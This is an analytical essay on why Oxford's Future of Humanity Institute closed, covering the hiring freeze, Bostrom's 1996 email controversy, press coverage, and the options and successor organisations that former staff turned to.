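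Cotton-Barratt's letter may have prolonged the freeze. He shared it with FHI's staff and some of the institute's allies, and it eventually reached the Faculty, though not through him. Bostrom called the letter well-meaning but "a bit of a facepalm". He blamed effective altruism's culture of extreme openness and said the letter "set us back administratively by about a year". His estimate may be biased, since the letter criticised him. But the Faculty may well have become less willing to make exceptions after reading a senior member of FHI's staff describe the same neglect.

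Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire, had planned to give large sums to causes close to FHI's. Ough recalls a summer when every other person in FHI's building seemed to be travelling to or from Bankman-Fried's base in the Bahamas. Bankman-Fried's companies then collapsed in a huge fraud. Ough dates the collapse to October 2022, but FTX, Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, filed for bankruptcy in November. The scandal embarrassed everyone associated with effective altruism. Ough imagines that the Faculty was displeased, but doesn't report that anyone there raised the matter.

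### The 1996 email

Bostrom sent the email at 23 to a transhumanist mailing list, in a discussion of offensive ways of communicating. He wrote that he liked blunt, "uncompromisingly objective" statements, especially repugnant ones, if they were correct. His example was the claim that Black people are less intelligent than white people, which he said he thought was true. He added that he didn't dislike Black people or want anyone to treat them badly, then used a racial slur to show how most listeners would understand the sentence. By his own account, he apologised within 24 hours.

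Émile Torres, a former longtermist turned critic, found the email many years later. (Longtermism is the view that protecting and improving the long-run future is a key moral priority.) Bostrom learned that Torres was about to publish it, so he released it himself with a new apology, which Sandberg posted on Twitter on 9 January 2023. Bostrom wrote that he completely repudiated "this disgusting email" and called unequal access to education, nutrition and healthcare deeply unfair. But he left open whether genes contribute to differences in cognitive ability between groups, saying this wasn't his area of expertise.

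Torres and other critics took both the email and the apology as evidence that eugenics motivates longtermism. Some FHI staff disapproved of the apology, and one former member called it "insensitive". In August 2023, the university cleared Bostrom and judged his apology sincere.

The email can't have caused the freeze, which began more than two years before the email became public. Oxford was already considering what to do with FHI by then. A commenter in *FHI has shut down yesterday*, another thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, was consulted for a review of FHI's position within the university before the controversy, and described the relationship as "already highly dysfunctional" at that point.

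The email may still have helped to end the institute. Bostrom's suspension kept him away from FHI for much of 2023. His staff asked the university about their future, but Ough heard that the university refused to discuss it with them because it was a matter for the director. Senior staff were looking for ways to save FHI around this time, without the person who could speak for it. FHI was vulnerable to this because it depended so heavily on one person.

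Bostrom says that when he asked, the university told him the email had not influenced the decision to close FHI. This denial is weak evidence, because an institution that had just cleared him could hardly have answered otherwise. Within a few months of his return, the Faculty decided not to renew the contracts.

Sandberg leaves all of this out of his pages on the final years and his lessons, along with Cotton-Barratt's letter and the collapse of FTX. He may have wanted to be kind to his colleagues, and he was right if he thought none of the three started the trouble. But a founder who relies on those pages won't learn that FHI lost its director for much of its last full year.

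### Oxford's reasons and the newspapers' reasons

Some press coverage gave more weight to ideology and scandal than to administration. *The Guardian*'s headline described FHI as "run by Elon Musk-backed philosopher", based on one donation from Musk. *Institute accused of 'eugenics on steroids' shut down by Oxford University*, in the student newspaper *Cherwell*, took its headline from Torres and described the scandals around Bostrom and Bankman-Fried.

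The coverage is a useful reminder that association with FHI had become embarrassing, which its former staff tend to treat as a side issue. But it is weak as an explanation of the closure. Cherwell quotes Torres's opinion of FHI's ideas but nobody who took part in the decision, and it cites no evidence that the Faculty objected to longtermism. The article even includes Sandberg's admission that FHI invested too little in university politics, which points to a more ordinary cause.

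In a separate statement to Cherwell, an Oxford spokesperson called the closure a "difficult decision" and thanked the research team, but gave no reason. The statement that Oxford sent to The Oxford Times and later to Ough refers only to a regular review of research structures. Neither statement mentions the freeze, the email or Bostrom. It is also unclear who made the decision. The closing statement on the Future of Humanity Institute website says that the Faculty chose not to renew the contracts, while the spokesperson told Cherwell that "Oxford University" had decided to close the institute.

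The remaining explanation is that the university lacked the operational capacity to manage FHI, which Bostrom says is the reason it gave him. This fits the start of the freeze quite well, when FHI had about forty staff and a large grant to spend, but it fits the closure less well because FHI was much smaller by late 2023 and should have needed less managing. But the freeze had also made it hard to replace the operations staff who used to do much of the administration, so even a small FHI may have relied more on the Faculty's own staff. The Faculty's freeze may therefore have helped cause a real shortage of capacity in 2023.

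Two other facts make it harder to believe that a lack of capacity was the only reason. Within four months of the closure, Oxford announced a new Human-Centered AI Lab in the same Faculty, which Ough assumes was a replacement for FHI. This suggests that the subject wasn't the problem, though it doesn't prove that the Faculty could have managed FHI, since a new lab doesn't start with years of accumulated quarrels. The Global Priorities Institute, which also studied large questions about the future and belonged to the same Faculty, stayed open after FHI closed. Ough describes it as less zany and easier for other academics to understand.

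## Whether to build another FHI, and where to house it

Near the end of the Final Report, Sandberg asks what it would take to replicate FHI and whether that would be a good idea. He answers the first question mostly with the comment from the unnamed member who doubts that FHI's structure would work without the right people and culture. Protection from outside constraints can help a lot when those are in place, but an administrator who copied the structure without them would be acting "like the cargo cult". The phrase comes from stories about Pacific islanders who built imitation airstrips after the Second World War, hoping planes would return with supplies.

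The member does think FHI left later founders proof that such an institute can exist, and results that made unusual topics easier to defend. Its culture also spread through effective altruism and the rationalist community, a movement devoted to clear reasoning, which grew partly out of a blog FHI helped to start.

This explanation is hard to test, because anyone can say that a failed copy of FHI had the wrong people. But FHI's last years suggest that the right people aren't enough. Ough writes that Sandberg, Toby Ord and Eric Drexler all stayed until the end, yet that the seminars were tailing off by late 2022. FHI's culture seems to have depended on a steady supply of newcomers, which the freeze cut off.

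Sandberg advises starting from the important topics and keeping them at the centre of both research and administration. That advice makes a close copy of FHI less attractive today. FHI chose AI when few academics worked on its dangers. GovAI, formerly FHI's AI governance team, writes in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) that the key question is "no longer whether AI will transform the world" but how decision-makers can shape the change. An institute that took over FHI's old topics would be joining a busy field, which FHI tried to avoid.

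### Why institutes should end

Sandberg thinks FHI could have achieved far more, but he takes some comfort that it didn't outlive its usefulness. He worries about organisations that lose their mission and go on using up money and people. In *Thoughts at the End of an Era*, he says this happens when a new group attracts imitators and opportunists who gradually push out its founders, or when the founders themselves turn into gatekeepers and administrators.

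A friend of Sandberg's suggested that every organisation should close after 20 years and be recreated only if it is still useful. FHI lasted almost 19 years, so the rule would hardly have affected it. Twenty years is long enough to develop a neglected topic, but a fixed closing date would probably make hiring difficult in the last few years, since able people are reluctant to join an institute that is about to close. A funder could get some of the same benefit by reviewing every few years whether the institute is still useful.

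Sandberg also hopes for more organisations like FHI "but not thinking alike", because a close-knit group can develop a deep body of thought, while separate groups can criticise one another, and some will survive if others fail. This hope conflicts a little with the unnamed member's optimism about FHI's culture. If new institutes recruit from networks where that culture has spread, they may well share FHI's assumptions. An institute that took up Carla Cremer's focus on institutions and incentives would give FHI's successors more to argue with.

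### What Oxford gave FHI, and what it cost

In his 2018 poem, Bostrom compares FHI's researchers to superheroes and asks why they shouldn't be based at Oxford, where their "spandex costumes blend in with the scholarly gowns". Sandberg recalls that many of FHI's topics once drew sneers, and the affiliation with Oxford made them harder to dismiss.

The career of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on the dangers of AI, suggests how much the Oxford affiliation helped. Yudkowsky had worked outside academia until he wrote a paper with Bostrom, which Ough treats as the moment Yudkowsky's unorthodox ideas entered academia. Bostrom's own reputation must also have helped, but he had built part of it at Oxford.

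Oxford also gave FHI doctoral students from many disciplines and a steady stream of visitors. FHI's first money came from James Martin's School, and FHI would have been unlikely to get it without the university, because Martin had given the money to Oxford. The School, under its director Ian Goldin, also pressed its researchers to explain how their work could change the world, and was willing to support their policy work abroad.

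In return, FHI had to follow rules written for a much larger organisation. New staff had to fit Oxford's pay scales, even when a donor was paying. At Trajan House, FHI's staff couldn't use the nap room because they were university employees. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)* repeated gossip that the university had told FHI to remove some plants because it couldn't commit to watering them. These things were minor by themselves, but they added to the obstacles to hiring and spending.

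Another question is what work belongs in a university. In *FHI has shut down yesterday*, one commenter sympathised with Oxford because some of FHI's output, such as a proposal for a national institute for biological security, looked like activism. Another replied that social scientists routinely make policy recommendations, many of them far more controversial. The reply seems right, especially since Martin's School had encouraged policy work. Projects that need software contractors or very quick decisions are harder to fit into a university, as FHI found with its pandemic forecasts.

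In *Thoughts at the End of an Era*, Sandberg compares Oxford to a coral reef, built up haphazardly over centuries and full of holes where colourful fish can hide. FHI "grew too big for its hole" and had to either stay exposed or enlarge the hole and upset its neighbours. If he is right, a university may suit an institute with three researchers much better than one with forty. The LessWrong commenter had also heard that FHI's trouble came largely from hiring many junior people, though another commenter said this was a small part of the cause.

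Sandberg now doubts that modern academia is the best place for the research he wants to do. He points out that think tanks, research start-ups and other new kinds of organisation do more and more research outside universities. A founder today therefore has more choice about where to house an institute than Bostrom had in 2005.

### The ways out that FHI considered

FHI's senior staff discussed at least four ways to save the institute. Ough describes all four, but explains the failure of only two.

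Under the first plan, Bostrom would have kept directing the research while a chief executive took over management. This would have addressed the main complaints in Owen Cotton-Barratt's resignation letter. Ough doesn't explain why the plan was never carried out. An outside chief executive would presumably have needed an exception to the hiring freeze and been paid on Oxford's salary scale. The plan would also have left the Faculty in control of hiring, so at most it could have repaired FHI's side of the relationship.

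FHI's staff also considered joining one of Oxford's colleges, which are self-governing and have their own money and employees. They could have kept the Oxford name while leaving the Faculty. Ough again doesn't say why this failed, but a college might have hesitated to take on an institute with a large budget and a history of quarrels.

The physics department made some sense as a home for FHI, because a large science department is probably more used to big grants and researchers on short contracts than a philosophy faculty is. FHI got as far as discussing a transfer with the physicists. Staff suspected that the Faculty of Philosophy had sabotaged the plan, but Ough reports no evidence for this.

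The fourth option was to leave the university, which staff were reluctant to do because they valued their association with Oxford. This option depended least on other parts of the university, but FHI might have had to leave grant money behind or ask its donors to make their grants again.

The Future of Humanity Foundation, a charity that might have run an independent FHI, already existed. According to Open Charities' *Future Of Humanity Foundation*, it dates from 23 November 2020, close to the start of the hiring freeze. The Charity Commission's *Future of Humanity Foundation* page describes it as existing partly to support FHI. It took in £270,351 in the year to March 2022 and spent £72,821. Its income was about a quarter of FHI's annual spending in 2017, so it would have needed far more money to take over the institute. It could have paid for some things outside the Faculty's accounts,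 but it couldn't create jobs at Oxford.

A fifth option would have been to close FHI in 2019 or 2020, when Bostrom wishes he had "pulled the plug". FHI would have closed near its peak, and its staff could have moved on together instead of leaving one by one. But some or all of its later work would have been lost, such as its advice to governments during the pandemic, a 2021 report on Britain's resilience to extreme risks and the programme on digital minds. Moving the institute out of Oxford at that point might have kept the staff together and allowed the work to continue.

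Bostrom is judging with hindsight, and the choice between leaving and waiting was harder at the time. FHI had just received a record grant, and the hiring freeze was occasionally lifted later, which must have made waiting seem reasonable. A founder could make this decision easier by agreeing with the main funder beforehand on when to leave, for example after a year in which the host has blocked all hiring.

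### Leaving Oxford and staying

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) did leave Oxford. Sandberg writes that it left to escape the Faculty's restrictions, but GovAI gave a more specific reason when it announced the change. Its director, Allan Dafoe, had the chance to take a senior role at the AI company DeepMind, and the university had said he couldn't hold both posts. Both accounts may be true. If GovAI had been happy at Oxford, it might have stayed and looked for a new director, and since it was leaving, it had reason to be polite about the university.

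When GovAI relaunched as a non-profit, it was hiring again, and it said the new structure gave it more flexibility and that it would expand its field-building. GovAI (2026) lists 11 new research scholars who joined in 2025 or soon after, more than the whole core research team at the end of 2020. It also lists three former scholars who were offered more permanent posts, and calls 2025 GovAI's most productive research year yet. GovAI has continued to publish in 2026, including a survey of 185 officials about how government workers use AI.

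GovAI's success is the best evidence that an FHI team could do well outside Oxford. But GovAI worked on a single topic that governments and companies increasingly cared about, and it left with trained people and a reputation from its time at the university. FHI as a whole had a much less obvious product to offer. GovAI's success is therefore weak evidence on whether a new group with an unfashionable topic should start outside a university.

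The example of the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), which studied how to do the most good, seemed to support staying. In both 2024 and 2025, Ough presented GPI as a comparable institute that had survived the Faculty's bureaucracy, and a commenter in the LessWrong thread suggested it had "navigated Oxford better".

That comparison is now out of date. The Global Priorities Institute closed at the end of July 2025, about fifteen months after FHI. GPI gave no reason on its website. The university may have wanted it to close, its money may have run out, or its staff may have decided to stop. It had received large sums from Open Philanthropy, FHI's main funder. In one round after February 2023, Open Philanthropy recommended £2,395,000 for GPI's operating costs, to be paid through both Oxford and an outside charity, the Effective Ventures Foundation. Having some of its money outside the university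 may have made GPI easier to run, but it didn't prevent the closure.

GPI's researchers published many papers in ordinary philosophy and economics journals, and its training programme for economists sent people on to Stanford, MIT and other leading universities. A faculty can easily recognise this kind of success, which may have helped GPI avoid FHI's quarrels. But GPI lasted only seven years, while FHI lasted almost nineteen. The cause of GPI's closure is unknown, so GPI is no longer good evidence that a conventional academic style protects an institute for long, and it is not evidence that the Faculty drives such institutes out.

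The Faculty can host institutes that depend on donors. The Institute for Ethics in AI is part of the Faculty and began in 2021, during FHI's freeze, with a donation from the financier Stephen Schwarzman, according to its *About the Institute*. FHI's old neighbour, the Uehiro Centre, survives as the Uehiro Oxford Institute, whose *New Interim Director for UOI* announced that Thomas Douglas would take over on 1 October 2026. Both institutes work on ethics, which fits a philosophy department more easily than insurance models or pandemic forecasts do.

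The Human-Centered AI Lab, which Oxford announced for the same Faculty in 2024, came closer to FHI's subject. Oxford promised "big-picture thinking" about how AI could help people flourish. Ough notes that the lab had entirely new staff and paid much more attention to classical philosophy. When Ough described it, the lab was still too new to have a long record.

### Cambridge, Stockholm and Berkeley

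Cambridge University has also hosted an institute of this kind, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which began in 2012. Sandberg calls the centre and FHI siblings and says they benefited from their different approaches to similar questions. In April 2024 he still counted the centre among the organisations he hoped would carry on this kind of work. By then, research on FHI's subject had lasted more than a decade at another old university. The centre had an executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, from the start, whereas FHI considered a chief executive only when it was already in trouble. This may have helped the centre, but the two universities differ in too many other ways to be sure.

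Forethought, a non-profit in Oxford with no ties to the university, studies the transition to superintelligent AI. According to Ough, its staff in 2025 included Ord, Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism who had also worked at GPI. They could stay near their old colleagues without working under Oxford's rules. But Ord and MacAskill already had academic reputations, so they needed the university's name much less than an unknown researcher would.

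Sandberg chose an option between a university and full independence, the Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research. It belongs to the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, which is academic but not part of a university. In the week he lost his job at FHI, Sandberg hoped the centre could become "something akin to FHI for all of northern Europe". Ough thought in 2025 that the new job would let Sandberg work on as wide a range of subjects as he had at FHI. The centre was then too new to show whether this kind of host avoids FHI's problems.

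Bostrom was less eager to run another institute. He told Ough that he'd had his "fill of academia" and was in no hurry to put on "the chains of bondage again". In April 2024 his website listed him as principal researcher at the Macrostrategy Research Initiative. A commenter on *FHI has shut down yesterday* noted that the initiative didn't seem to have a website yet. A small organisation like this may suit a researcher who already has ideas and readers, but it doesn't replace FHI's training of new people unless it grows and takes on the management that Bostrom was glad to leave behind.

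The most direct attempt to copy FHI was a proposal to found an "FHI of the West" in Berkeley, California, which Ough still described as a proposal in 2025. There it would be separate from Oxford's administration. But if its founders recruited mainly from the rationalist and effective altruist networks, many of their recruits would already share FHI's culture, and the founders would have to look elsewhere for the disagreement Sandberg wanted.
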